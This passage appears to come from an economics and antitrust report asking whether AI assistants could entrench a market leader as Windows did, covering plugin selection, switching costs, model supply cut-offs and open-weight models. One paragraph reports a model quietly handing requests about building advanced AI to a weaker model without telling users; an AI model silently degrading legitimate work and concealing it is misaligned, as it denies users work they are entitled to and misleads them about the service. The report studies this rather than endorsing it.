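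*Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) uses the term "shadow principals" for developers, platforms and advertisers whose interests an agent may serve alongside its user's. *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (Colville, 2026) warns that a dominant agent could charge sellers high commissions and favor partners who pay. Users can partly protect themselves by naming the plugin they want, but this doesn't help those who don't know which service to use.

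OpenAI also has its own products to favor. In September 2026 it introduced apps for documents, spreadsheets and slides, which Shipper described as meant to replace tools such as Google Docs, Microsoft Word and Notion. If ChatGPT opens its own editor whenever someone asks for a report, Notion could lose business even if its plugin is still available. But Shipper found that an agent worked faster in OpenAI's editor than in Google Docs, so opening it could also benefit users. The D.C. Circuit faced the same difficulty in deciding which parts of Windows' design were improvements.

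Control over selection mainly gives ChatGPT power over plugin makers. It doesn't automatically protect ChatGPT from Claude or Gemini, and can even help them. A hotel site that has to pay ChatGPT 10% of each booking would have a reason to support a rival that charges 5%. This control entrenches ChatGPT only if it brings ChatGPT something that rivals can't get, such as exclusive partners, better knowledge of what works or better prices.

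Exclusive deals would be the most direct threat to rival assistants. If the leading assistant's developer promised top ranking to any booking service that stayed off other assistants, a low porting cost would no longer help rivals. Microsoft's exclusive deals with internet providers worked similarly.

#### Learning from use

Each time someone accepts a booking, corrects a date or complains about a seller, the assistant's maker can learn which plugins work. A larger assistant sees more of these cases. Catalini and colleagues expect records of disputes and failures to keep their value even when agents can copy everything else, because the records make it cheaper to check an agent's work. In simplified form, their model gives the cost of having a person check one case as

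*w* × *t* ÷ (*S* × *χ*)

where *w* is the checker's wage, *t* is the time it takes to find out whether the result was right, *S* is the checker's experience and *χ* grows with the store of past cases. Suppose a disputed booking costs $30 to check when *χ* is 1. A company whose records raise *χ* to 3 pays $10, while a newcomer with an identical catalogue still pays $30.

This is a theory, and the paper does not estimate *χ* for any assistant. The advantage also depends on how quickly extra records lose value. If a company learns almost nothing from its ten-thousandth disputed hotel booking, a medium-sized rival can learn nearly as much as the leader.

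#### Better prices for the largest assistant

*Fueling Concentration* (Agranat and Gal, 2025) describes a feedback loop that would work even if every assistant had the same plugins. When many people let one agent decide where to buy, the agent can threaten to take them all elsewhere. A shop that gets a quarter of its customers through one agent may have to offer that agent better terms. Those terms attract more users, which increases the agent's bargaining power. The agent can also combine its customers across products, so a store that sells both flashlights and tomatoes might offer better terms to an agent with a modest share of the buyers of each.

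Suppose a hotel takes 5% off a $200 room for travelers who book through the assistant that brings it the most guests. A traveler then saves $10 by using that assistant, even though the hotel's plugin works equally well in all of them. Agranat and Gal trace their concern to the Microsoft cases, but this version is harder to escape in one way, because making plugins cheaper to port would not weaken it.

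The loop depends on people letting assistants decide where they shop, and few seem to do so yet. OpenAI announced a checkout inside ChatGPT in September 2025. The Decoder's *ChatGPT users research products but won't buy there* reported that by the following March only about a dozen of Shopify's millions of merchants were selling through it, and that OpenAI had decided to let apps handle purchases instead. OpenAI is trying again with ChatGPT Wallet, but launched it to a limited group. For now OpenAI's control over payment is weak. Its control over identity is also weak, because its login started with only a few partners.

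### Are ChatGPT's extensions like Microsoft's Java?

Microsoft's Java tools included commands that worked only on Windows, and programmers who relied on them found that their programs didn't run elsewhere. OpenAI has similarly extended the shared standard for plugin panels with functions that only ChatGPT supports, including pop-up windows, a payment screen and access to the user's ChatGPT files. Plugins that rely on these functions could fail to run on other assistants.

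The main difference is that Microsoft misled developers about the limitation, while OpenAI is open about it. OpenAI's *Add UI to your MCP server* advises developers to build on the shared standard first, add ChatGPT's functions only where the standard has no equivalent, and provide a fallback for other assistants where practical. The D.C. Circuit objected to Microsoft's deception, not to incompatibility itself, so OpenAI's extensions look more like the conduct the court allowed.

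The two companies also moved in opposite directions. Microsoft started from Sun's design and made its version less compatible. After building a small ChatGPT app, Haldar wrote in *The Birth of a New Platform* that OpenAI at first "simply made up its own conventions" on top of MCP. OpenAI later helped create the shared standard, and its *Plugin UI changelog* records further steps toward it. In July, for example, OpenAI retired one of its own settings in favor of the shared one. But the changelog also lists new functions that work only in ChatGPT, including one from March that lets a panel open files from the user's ChatGPT library.

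The shared standard didn't cover everything in practice. In *MCP Apps open standard migration* (2026), a developer who had tried to use only the standard reported that ChatGPT still required OpenAI's own code to list the outside websites from which a panel may load material and to save a panel's state. Adding this code is a small job compared with porting a Windows program, but a developer would have to discover that it was needed and maintain it.

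The sidebar apps and file editors that OpenAI introduced in September 2026 could make porting a plugin to another assistant much more expensive. With $100,000 of extra work, the developer in the porting example would need 500,000 users on the second assistant, and with $500,000 the developer would again need 2.5 million. A restaurant search will probably never cost that much to port, but a full video editor built around ChatGPT's sidebar might. Such extensions can therefore recreate part of the Windows barrier without any deception, most likely for the largest and most complicated plugins.

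### What evidence would change this assessment?

The most useful evidence would be data on cancellations. If people with five plugins canceled much less often than similar people with none, plugins would look more like Windows applications. But people who like an assistant are also more likely to connect plugins to it, so the plugins may not be why they stay. A cleaner test would be whether users switch when a popular service leaves one assistant and stays on another. If many did, they would be choosing an assistant for its plugins.

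Counting the plugins that rivals share with the leader, weighted by use, would show whether rivals lack much of its catalogue. If the plugins that account for most plugin use on ChatGPT were missing from Claude and Gemini a year from now, low porting costs would no longer be reassuring. It would also help to know how many plugins don't work properly without ChatGPT's own functions.

Researchers outside the company could test plugin selection by sending an assistant thousands of hotel requests, varying which plugins are installed, and comparing its choices with the prices and rooms available elsewhere. A consistent preference for paying partners would show that the company was using its power over developers. To show that this power also protected the assistant from rivals, researchers would need evidence of exclusive deals, or of better prices that the maker of a smaller assistant had asked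 for and couldn't get.

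## How costly is it to leave one assistant for another?

A private user can move from ChatGPT to Claude or Gemini in about an hour and lose little of value. A company needs weeks, mostly to retest its workflows and retrain its staff. Personal agents that log in to people's accounts and act on their own will probably be harder to leave, but there is little evidence yet on how much harder.

Because of the applications barrier, a Windows user in 1999 could not comfortably leave until thousands of developers had moved too. Someone who changes assistants doesn't have to wait for anyone else, so a rival can win users one at a time. Switching costs still help the leader, because the rival has to be enough better to justify the trouble.

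### Memory and chat history

Assistants usually keep a memory and a chat history for each user. The memory is a short profile, which might record that someone is a vegetarian with two children and likes brief answers. The chat history is the full text of past conversations.

An assistant's memory of a user is easy to move. A user switching to Claude pastes a prepared prompt into the old assistant, then copies the resulting summary of stored memories into Claude's settings. According to Anthropic's *Switch to Claude without starting over*, this takes under a minute. Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* describes a similar tool. The method works with almost any assistant, because the old one only has to answer a question. But the answer may be incomplete, and the user may not notice until the new assistant makes a recommendation that ignores a missing detail, such as a dietary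 restriction.

Chat history is harder to move. Gemini accepts export files of up to 5 GB each from ChatGPT and Claude, and users can then continue their old conversations. The import can take up to a day and works only for adults with personal accounts, so it does not help companies. Google at first excluded the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, but British users now have the feature, according to Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*.

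Meta also accepts chat files from other services, according to Tech and Social Cohesion's *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (2026), while Claude takes only a memory summary. A Taiwanese guide by 蘇 (2026), *換AI不用重教一次！Claude⇄ChatGPT雙向搬家*, found that full chat histories don't transfer between Claude and ChatGPT in either direction. Users can still download and search their old conversations, but can't continue them in the new assistant. A common file format would help. The Data Transfer Initiative, a nonprofit that works on moving data between online services, has written one and describes it in *AI & Data Portability*.

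Some people may not want to move everything, because a chat history can include health worries and family arguments, and Google uses imported chats to train its models. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, has built a free tool called Selective Memory that flags sensitive conversations in an export file so that the user can remove them before moving the rest. It runs on the user's computer but requires installing the programming language Python, which will put most people off.

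### Instructions, skills and permissions

Saved instructions are plain text, so anyone can copy them to another assistant. Skills are nearly as easy to move because many products use the same file format. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examined the source code of eleven coding agents, which write and edit software. Nine could use skills in this format, and eight supported MCP.

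The source-code study also found that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, could import sessions and settings from Anthropic's Claude Code. This shows that OpenAI thought it was worth making switching easier, but source code can't show how many people switched.

Codex's importer has improved quickly. *The /import Expansion in v0.145* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that the first version handled only Claude Code's settings, skills and session history. By July 21 it also covered plugins, MCP servers, commands and project memories, and it worked with Cursor, another coding tool. According to the technology site KOCPC, OpenAI added an option in August to keep the imported work up to date automatically. A programmer can therefore try Codex for a month without giving up Claude Code.

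The importer still has gaps. Classmethod's *I tried importing Claude Code's settings and chat history* found in June that the importer picked up at most 50 chats from the past 30 days and skipped some hooks, which are small scripts that run at set points in a task. OpenAI's *Migrate to Codex* tells users to check permissions and custom logins by hand.

Moving skills from ChatGPT to Claude takes more manual work, since the user has to compress each skill's folder and upload it. A browser tool called GPT2Skill can convert a custom GPT's instructions and files into a Claude skill, according to AI Productivity's *GPT2Skill Converts ChatGPT Custom GPTs Into Claude Skills*. OpenAI is retiring custom GPTs, so their owners will have to do some rebuilding even if they stay, and leaving now takes unusually little extra work.

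Account permissions don't move with the user. According to Anthropic's instructions, sign-ins, connectors and "Always allow" choices stay behind even when someone moves Claude Desktop to a new computer. A person with ten connected services has to sign in to each one again. This is annoying but sensible, because a file containing working logins for someone's email and bank would be dangerous to lose.

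### What a company has to redo

Suppose a firm uses an assistant to sort 10,000 invoices a month and has spent half a year adjusting its prompts to suit one model. If a new model sorts 98% of the invoices the same way, it sorts the other 200 differently, and somebody has to work out which model was right.

A firm that switches assistants may need to rewrite its prompts, but it can reuse good tests. If it has saved a few hundred invoices with known correct answers, it can check any new model in a day. A firm that has relied on employees to notice mistakes has to relearn where the new model goes wrong. Much of this switching cost therefore depends on how well the firm kept records before it considered switching.

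No tool can transfer staff training or security approval to a new assistant. Employees have to learn what the new assistant does well, and the security team has to check how its supplier stores data and who can see it. A firm that has already approved both assistants can skip the security check.

An employer may also control whether employees can take their conversations with them. On Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, members can't export their own data unless an owner turns the feature on, and organizations set up for US health privacy rules can't turn it on at all.

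Fideres, an economics consultancy, thinks these accumulated workflows, connectors and habits will do more to keep business customers than the quality of the model. It compares them to SAP's business software, which companies rarely abandon because they have spent years customizing it. Assistants may become that hard to leave, but some firms are not yet so tied to theirs. When the software company Quilt moved from ChatGPT to Claude, it gave staff steps for transferring their memories and told them that all of it was optional.

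### How often do people switch?

Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, surveyed AI users in late 2025, mainly through Reddit and professional networks. Their main sample had 237 people, of whom 170 gave complete answers about which assistants they had used in the past six months. Among those 170, 82.4% had used at least two and 52.9% had used three or more. Awan and colleagues concluded that switching costs are negligible.

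That conclusion is too strong. Nearly 80% of the respondents used AI every day, and about half were software developers or students, so they were probably more willing than most people to try new products. Someone who used Gemini for a few weeks in the summer and then dropped it could also count as using two assistants. Moore's traffic data showed much less overlap between ChatGPT and Gemini within a single week. Both findings can be right if many people try several assistants but rely mostly on one.

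The survey also asked subscribers what they would do if the price rose by 25%. Among the 69 who paid for ChatGPT, 43.5% said they would stay on the same plan, 21.7% would move to a cheaper one, 20.3% would leave for a rival, and 14.5% would give up AI tools altogether. If subscribers lost nothing by leaving and the rivals were just as good, far more should have chosen a rival.

The same answers suggest that OpenAI has little power over its price. After a 25% price rise, the 43.5% of subscribers who stayed would bring in about 54% of the original revenue (0.435 × 1.25). Even if everyone who downgraded kept paying the old price, the total would reach only 76%. The real loss would probably be smaller, because people often say in surveys that they would cancel and then don't. Microsoft, by contrast, could have profited from a price rise, at least in the short term.

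ChatGPT loses users to its rivals. Of the 14 respondents who had switched to Claude as their main assistant, 11 came from ChatGPT, as did 18 of the 21 who had switched to Gemini. These samples are very small, and ChatGPT has the most users to lose.

People who had started with ChatGPT rated it 4.16 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.82 from those who had tried another assistant first. Awan and colleagues suspect that habit explains the gap. People who started with ChatGPT and disliked it may also have already left, so that only satisfied users remained to answer.

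#### Have the leaders changed?

Fideres puts the combined usage share of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude at about 85% in 2025 and 91% in 2026, though it took the figures from a little-known statistics site. If the increase is real, it is bad news for smaller companies, but it doesn't show that users are stuck with any one of the three.

ChatGPT has led among consumers since it came out in 2022. But Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI by mid-2025 among businesses that connect their own software to a model, according to a survey of 150 technical leaders by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that is an investor in Anthropic. The survey also found that most organizations used several models at once. Windows, by comparison, was still far ahead a decade after the Microsoft trial.

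However, price alone doesn't determine which model businesses use. OpenRouter lets developers reach many companies' models through one account. From May to September 2025, closed models handled about 80% of its tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), although they cost roughly six times as much as open-weight models. Developers can try another model by changing one setting, so the effort of connecting to a new one explains little of the closed models' share. Quality, trust and the work of retesting prompts may all contribute, but the usage figures don't show how much each matters.

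Investors also seem to expect customers to stay. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets*, looked at what happened when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a strong open-weight model, in July 2026. Futures tied to Anthropic and OpenAI fell by 1.8% and 5.0%, while shares in Zhipu AI, a rival Chinese lab, fell by 35.1%. Taboga's explanation is that customers buy a whole service rather than a set of weights, and that switching costs, bundling and trust protect the companies that provide one. But other news moved the markets on the same days, and the futures were thinly traded, so this is weak evidence.

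### Would people keep two personal agents?

All these figures concern chatbots and models, and may not apply to personal agents such as OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse. Someone can ask Claude and Gemini the same question and compare the answers in a minute. But two agents with access to the same inbox might both make the same dinner reservation or pay the same bill, so a user who kept both would have to divide the work between them, perhaps by using one for travel and the other for household bills.

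Using a second agent also adds risk. If each agent has a 1% chance per year of leaking the user's data, using two raises the chance of a leak to about 2%. Agents also take much longer to judge than chatbots, since a user may need months to find out whether an agent reliably cancels free trials before they start charging.

The longer an agent works for someone, the more records it holds of things the person has forgotten. Dorri and Zwick (2025), in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, argue that this gives the company behind the AI power over the user. They expect the effect to be strongest in long relationships that cover several areas of life, such as work, health and money. A personal agent fits that description well. Their paper is theoretical and has no data.

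A running agent is also harder to move than its instructions. Claude Desktop can copy scheduled tasks from one setup to another on the same computer, but it doesn't copy the sign-ins, and some tasks then pause whenever they need approval. A weekly grocery order, for example, could go unplaced until someone noticed that it needed approval. Anthropic built this process for its own product, so a move to another company's agent will probably go less smoothly.

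#### Can the new agent do the moving?

The best argument that agents will be easy to leave is that switching is the kind of tedious work people want agents to do. A new agent could read the old one's files, list the recurring tasks, rewrite the instructions and ask the user to sign in to each service.

Some of the work of switching assistants is already automated. 蘇 recommends a method in which Claude reads the user's exported conversations and writes a file for ChatGPT, with separate sections for lasting preferences, current projects and information that may be out of date. Data Transfer Initiative's *A turning point for AI portability* (2026) describes another tool, which turns a full ChatGPT archive into background knowledge for an agent. Fideres accepts that AI may become good enough to convert a company's workflows and connectors too, which would undercut its prediction of lock-in.

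The new agent can't approve its own access, though, and it can't recover what the old company doesn't export, such as a record of which hotels the old agent rejected and why. The old company also has little reason to help. The Data Transfer Initiative worries that AI companies will go back to using people's own data to keep them from leaving, because doing so is profitable. Unless companies do that, agents will probably make it easy to move information. People will still need time to trust a new agent with their money.

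### A household and a firm change assistants

Suppose a couple with a teenage child move from ChatGPT to Gemini. They have been using a Dot to reorder groceries and track bills. Suppose also that a 500-person engineering firm moves from Claude to ChatGPT and has 40 shared workflows to transfer.

| | Household | Firm |
|---|---|---|
| Moves in about an hour | The adults' memories and saved instructions; logins for the main services. The chat history may take until the next day | Each programmer's skills, settings and recent Claude Code sessions, once the firm has approved and installed ChatGPT |
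| Takes weeks | Finding every bill and renewal that the Dot handled; correcting the new assistant's guesses about the family's tastes | Security and legal review; testing the 40 workflows; reconnecting internal systems; training staff |
| Lost | The teenager's chats, which Gemini won't import; the Dot's record of past decisions | The ability to continue ordinary Claude chats and older coding sessions; staff's knowledge of Claude's quirks |

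The household's biggest risk is losing a task that everyone has forgotten the Dot does. If the Dot renews the car insurance every March, nobody will notice that the task has been dropped until March. The couple can avoid most such problems by asking the Dot for a list of its recurring tasks before they cancel and by keeping both subscriptions for a month.

The firm's costs are mostly wages. As an illustration, suppose each of the 500 employees loses three hours to training and early mistakes. At $60 an hour, that costs $90,000. Testing the workflows at ten hours each costs $24,000, and 200 hours of security and legal review cost $12,000. Paying for both assistants for two months, at $30 per person per month, adds $30,000. The total is $156,000, or $312 per employee.

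If Claude's price rose by 25% and ChatGPT's stayed at $30, the firm would save $3,750 a month by switching and would need about three and a half years to recover the cost, so it would probably stay. But if ChatGPT saved each employee one hour a month more than Claude did, the firm would gain $30,000 a month and recover the cost in a little over five months. The maker of an assistant could therefore raise its price somewhat without losing this customer, but it couldn't fall far behind in quality.

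A rival could also cover the firm's switching costs by offering about ten months of free service. In the Windows example, a rival had to pay for thousands of ports before it knew whether any users would come. The maker of a rival assistant can offer free service to one firm at a time and pays only when a firm signs up.

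## What changes when the scarce input is the model?

In the 1990s IBM could write an operating system but could not get enough other companies to write programs for it. The maker of a new AI assistant has almost the opposite problem. It can connect to most plugins cheaply and win users one at a time, but it needs a model nearly as good as the best ones and enough chips to run it for everyone who signs up. Few companies have both, and a newcomer without them has to rent a model, often from a company that sells a competing assistant.

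The main objection to comparing AI assistants with Windows is that the scarce input is good models rather than applications, and it is largely right. But the shortage of good models protects a small group of companies instead of a single leader, and a newcomer has more ways around it than IBM had around the shortage of applications for OS/2.

### What does a frontier model cost?

A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competitive chatbot in January 2025, early reports put its budget at a few million dollars, but that figure covered only the immediate cost of the launch. *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (Barnett, 2026) cites industry estimates of about $500 million for development and infrastructure together.

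Staying at the frontier costs far more. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) cites a Bloomberg estimate that Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon would make $610 billion in capital investments in 2026, about three times as much as in 2024. By October, according to Fortune, the companies' own plans totaled as much as $740 billion. The money also pays for data centers that serve customers and for some things unrelated to AI, so it isn't just the cost of training models, but it gives a rough sense of the computing power a newcomer would have to compete with. Even Apple, which could have afforded to try to build a frontier model, chose to use Google's.

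Suppose a newcomer spends $5 billion a year on research and training, and each subscriber brings in $100 a year after the cost of running the model. It needs 50 million subscribers to break even. Connecting 10,000 plugins at $5,000 each, as in the earlier example, would add $50 million, or 1% of that annual budget.

Money gets a newcomer further in AI than it did in operating systems in the 1990s. A rival to Windows had to persuade thousands of developers, each of whom was waiting for the others to commit, but a few rich investors can pay for an AI model by themselves. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and within about two years it had a model that competed with the leaders. Customers were harder to get, and in March 2026 Brookings still did not consider xAI a significant player.

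Growth is also more expensive than it was for Microsoft. An extra copy of Windows cost almost nothing to make, but every request to an assistant uses computing power. If serving a free user costs $1 a month, serving 100 million costs $1.2 billion a year, and the newcomer also has to obtain the chips. *AI Neutrality*, a Vanderbilt University report (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026), describes a Federal Trade Commission finding that one large cloud company gave a startup lower priority for leading chips so that it could supply its partner, a big model developer.

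### Who depends on whom?

Microsoft courted developers because people bought Windows in large part for the programs developers wrote. AI companies want developers too, but mainly as paying customers. For example, the coding tool Cursor sends a programmer's request and the relevant code to a model such as Claude, which returns suggested changes. Cursor's maker pays to use the model. If Anthropic stopped supplying Claude, Cursor would have to rely on other models.

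The supplier can also enter its customer's business. In February 2025, Anthropic launched its own coding agent, Claude Code, which competed with Cursor, then one of its best customers. By March 2026, according to market data that Brookings cites, Claude Code, Cursor and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot had roughly equal shares and together held over 70% of the market. Anthropic had also just released tools for legal and financial work, and shares in Thomson Reuters and RELX, which sell specialized services to those professions, had fallen. Brookings thinks AI companies are moving into applications because their models are becoming hard to tell apart, so selling access to them may not earn enough to pay for the data centers.

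Microsoft also competed with companies that wrote for Windows, for instance by selling Word against WordPerfect. But people who had bought Windows and WordPerfect could keep using both, whatever Microsoft did next, whereas an application that rents a model needs the model's supplier every time it runs.

Suppose a company charges $20 a month for an application and spends $12 of that on a model. If the supplier raises its price by 25%, the company pays $15 and its margin falls from $8 to $5. If the same computing costs the supplier $6, the supplier can sell its own application for $20 and keep $14.

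### What happened to Windsurf

By April 2025 Windsurf, a startup with a popular coding tool, had annual revenue of about $100 million. Its users could choose among several models, but Claude was the default. In early May the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy the company for $3 billion.

About a month later, Anthropic cut off nearly all of Windsurf's direct access to the Claude 3.5 and 3.7 models, with less than a week's notice. Windsurf, which Cognition later bought, wrote in *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (Cognition, 2025) that it had been willing to pay for the capacity. It looked for other companies that could supply Claude, stopped offering these models directly to free users, and discounted Google's Gemini. Ramzanali and Rajan cite press reports that some frustrated users left for competing tools.

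Anthropic gave two reasons for cutting Windsurf's access to Claude. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) quotes Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, as saying it "would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Kaplan also said Anthropic was short of computing power.

Ramzanali and Rajan suggest competition between Windsurf and Claude Code as another possible motive. Later events fit Kaplan's explanation better. OpenAI's purchase fell through, Google hired Windsurf's chief executive, and in mid-July Cognition agreed to buy the rest of the company. Two days later, Windsurf announced that all its paying users had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4, a newer model. Windsurf still competed with Claude Code, as did Cognition's own coding agent, but OpenAI was no longer about to buy Windsurf.

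Even on the kinder explanation, the episode is bad for startups that depend on Claude. Such a company is worth less to OpenAI if it may lose Claude as soon as OpenAI makes an offer. Its founders could therefore lose a buyer without any dispute with their supplier.

### Other refusals

Anthropic has cut off larger rivals too. In August 2025 it ended OpenAI's access to Claude, saying OpenAI had used the models to test GPT-5 before its launch. In January 2026 it blocked xAI, which had been using Claude through Cursor. Ramzanali and Rajan found this especially worrying because Anthropic was deciding who its own customer, Cursor, could serve.

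The suppliers' contracts allow much of this. Brookings quotes Anthropic's commercial terms, which forbid customers to use its services "to build a competing product or service" or to train competing models. The passages it quotes from Google and OpenAI forbid only the development of competing models. Read literally, Anthropic's wording could cover any coding tool, including Cursor, although Anthropic has continued to supply many such tools.

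Anthropic also restricted its strongest models. In April 2026 it announced Mythos but kept it from the public, partly because the model was so good at getting past cybersecurity defenses. In June it released Fable 5, a model of the same class. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that Fable 5 was handing some requests about building advanced AI to a weaker model without telling users. After researchers complained, Anthropic apologized and agreed to tell users whenever this happened, but it kept the restriction. It said that its terms bar customers from using Claude to create competing AI systems, that it did not want to help foreign adversaries catch up with the United States, and that the vast majority of coding and machine-learning work was unaffected.

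A restriction like this could make good models scarcer in the future, because AI companies use their models to build the next ones. Suppose the company with the best model can do a year's research in eight months, and a rival with the second-best model needs ten. After two years the leader has done 36 months' worth of work and the rival about 29, which adds about seven months to the lead. Ramzanali and Rajan doubt that the lead would keep changing hands if models became better than people at improving themselves.

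### Why US law seldom forces a supplier to sell

US antitrust law generally lets a company choose its customers, even if it has a monopoly. The best-known exception is *Aspen Skiing* (1985). One company owned three of the four ski mountains at Aspen, Colorado, and for years had sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. It then ended the arrangement and refused to sell the smaller company lift tickets for a package of its own, even at the full retail price. The smaller company's share of Aspen's skiers fell from about 20% to 11% in four years. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the larger company, which had given up sales and annoyed its own customers without a convincing business reason.

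In *Trinko* (2004), the Court made clear that this exception is narrow. A law firm that was an AT&T phone customer complained that Verizon was slow to give competitors the access to its local network that a telecommunications law required. The Court rejected the antitrust claim and placed *Aspen Skiing* "at or near the outer boundary" of liability. It thought that companies would invest less if they had to share what they built, and that judges were poorly placed to set the price and terms of sharing.

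A supplier that raises its price instead of refusing to sell is also usually safe from antitrust liability. In *linkLine* (2009) the Court held that a company with no duty to supply a rival has no duty to charge a wholesale price that leaves the rival a profit, though its retail prices must not be illegally low. The developer of the $20 application in the earlier example would probably have no case.

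Windsurf's situation had some features of *Aspen Skiing*. Anthropic had supplied Windsurf voluntarily, sold the same service to others, and turned away a customer willing to pay. But Anthropic did not have a monopoly. Menlo Ventures estimated Anthropic's share of business spending on model access at 40% at the end of 2025, compared with 27% for OpenAI and 21% for Google. Courts rarely find monopoly power in a company with less than half the market. Anthropic also had ordinary business reasons for its decision, since computing power was scarce and OpenAI was its main competitor.

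The case against Microsoft was stronger because most of it concerned conditions that Microsoft imposed on other companies, such as its exclusive deals with internet providers. Anthropic's conduct would be closer to Microsoft's if it sold Cursor access to Claude only on the condition that Cursor drop OpenAI's models. A ban on building competing products falls somewhere in between, because it limits what customers may make but not whose models they may buy.

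Microsoft won a case about withdrawing access. While developing Windows 95, it let Novell, which then owned WordPerfect, see certain functions that it later decided not to support for outside programs. Novell sued, and a federal appeals court ruled in *Novell v. Microsoft* (2013) that Microsoft had no duty to keep cooperating. The 2002 decree did require Microsoft to disclose some APIs, but only as a remedy for separate antitrust violations.

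### Do partnerships help newcomers or trap them?

Barnett thinks regulators worry too much about the ties between AI developers and large technology companies. He sees these partnerships as a sensible division of labor. A young developer has the expertise to build a model but lacks money and data centers, and a cloud company has plenty of both. Ordinary venture investors may not want to risk billions of dollars on a company with no profits. Microsoft committed about $13 billion to OpenAI from 2019 onward. This backing probably brought ChatGPT to market sooner and helped OpenAI overtake Google, whose researchers had invented much of the underlying technology.

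Barnett also points out that most of these partnerships are not exclusive. OpenAI originally had to buy all its cloud computing from Microsoft. In January 2025 this became a right for Microsoft to match other offers, which Microsoft gave up in October 2025. OpenAI has also licensed ChatGPT to Apple and undercut Microsoft's prices for AI software. If Microsoft was trying to keep OpenAI's technology to itself, it failed. Barnett argues that anyone who wants to restrict such deals should first explain how OpenAI could have entered the market as quickly without one.

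Ramzanali and Rajan see conflicts of interest in the same ties. Microsoft and Nvidia have invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Amazon and Google have also invested in Anthropic. The model developers also invest in their own customers. OpenAI's startup fund, for example, owns part of Harvey, a legal software company that uses OpenAI's models, so OpenAI has a reason to treat Harvey better than other legal startups. The Vanderbilt and Brookings reports both favor rules requiring model suppliers to treat similar customers alike.

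Barnett and his critics are mostly talking about different relationships. Barnett's best evidence concerns cloud companies that finance model developers, while his critics' concerns model developers that supply application makers. A partnership with a cloud company can help a new model developer enter the market, and that developer can later shut out the application makers it supplies.

On the first relationship, Barnett has the better argument, because without such partners there might be fewer frontier developers today. But OpenAI was tied to Microsoft's cloud for more than five years, and it got out of that arrangement only once it was among the most sought-after companies in the world. A weaker startup might not get such good terms. On the second, Windsurf's one six-week interruption shows that the danger is real, but not that it is common.

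### How scarce are good models?

#### Other suppliers

A company that loses access to one model can usually switch to another. Brookings concedes that a refusal to supply a model might not work today because several suppliers offer equally capable coding models. Windsurf, for example, later offered more than 20 models from companies including OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. No supplier's lead has been secure either. By Menlo's figures, OpenAI's market share fell from half at the end of 2023 to about a quarter two years later.

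Brookings' argument is in tension with its description of models as commodities, because a commodity seller can't do much harm by refusing to sell. Refusal is a serious threat only while one supplier's model is clearly better than the rest, or if all the good suppliers refuse at once.

The first situation can arise each time a company releases a major new model. Ramzanali and Rajan warn of a "serial monopoly", in which companies take turns being dominant for a few months at a time. A startup with six months' cash might not survive one of those turns.

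The second situation could arise because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all sell coding agents. A startup with a much better one would threaten all three, so each would have the same reason to refuse it. That makes all three refusals more likely than if the suppliers decided independently. If each independently had a 20% chance of refusing a particular startup, all three would refuse fewer than one startup in a hundred.

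#### Open-weight models

No supplier can cut off a company that has already downloaded the model it uses. In late 2026 the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were some months behind the best closed ones. This delay hardly matters for booking a restaurant, but it does for difficult programming, where a slightly better model can save hours of work. The delay could also matter more if progress speeds up. At double the speed, a six-month delay would leave as large a gap in ability as a one-year delay did before.

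Barnett compares open-weight models to Android, which Google gave away to phone makers from 2008. By his figures, Nokia's Symbian system fell from a 37% share in early 2009 to 4% in early 2014. Android shows how fast a free product can displace an established one, but Google could afford to give it away because it earned money from search and advertising. The developer of an open-weight model also needs a way to pay for the next version, or it may stop publishing its weights.

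American companies are using Chinese open models more. In March 2026 Brookings wrote that startups welcomed them but large companies made little use of them. The Record reported that by November the Republican chairs of two House committees had named Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's maker among the companies that had adopted Chinese models. The chairs called this a security risk and wanted to bar the models from federal contract work. If Congress agreed, companies that sell to the government would lose their best protection against a closed supplier.

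#### Learning from a rival's answers

A developer can also copy some of a model's abilities without having its weights. In this process, called distillation, the developer sends the model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models.

Distilling a model is easier than cloning the Windows APIs, which IBM tried and failed to do. One faulty function in a clone could crash a program, whereas a distilled model is still useful if its answers are slightly worse than the original's.

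But the copier is always trying to match a product that keeps changing, as IBM was. It can't start until customers have access to the original, so it can't learn from a model like Mythos while the developer keeps it private. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all forbid customers to train competing models this way, and they can close accounts that send suspicious numbers of questions. The copier also still has to pay for the chips to run its model for millions of people.

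### Nvidia and Hugging Face

Open-weight models are useful only if developers can find them. Most developers look for them on Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish a model for others to download. In September 2026 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion. *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026) says the site has more than 3 million models and 18 million users. Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promised that the site would stay open to every model developer and that nobody would have to use Nvidia's chips.

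The Justice Department is looking into Nvidia's Hugging Face deal, which Nvidia expects to complete in the first half of 2027. Officials want to know whether Nvidia would "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and whether it could use Hugging Face to hurt rivals, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026).

Nvidia would find it hard to keep a model off the market this way, because a model is a set of files that its developer can publish elsewhere. Even a very large model, at a terabyte, takes little more than two hours to copy over a fast office connection. Nvidia also gains when more companies run their own models, because many of them buy its chips to do so.

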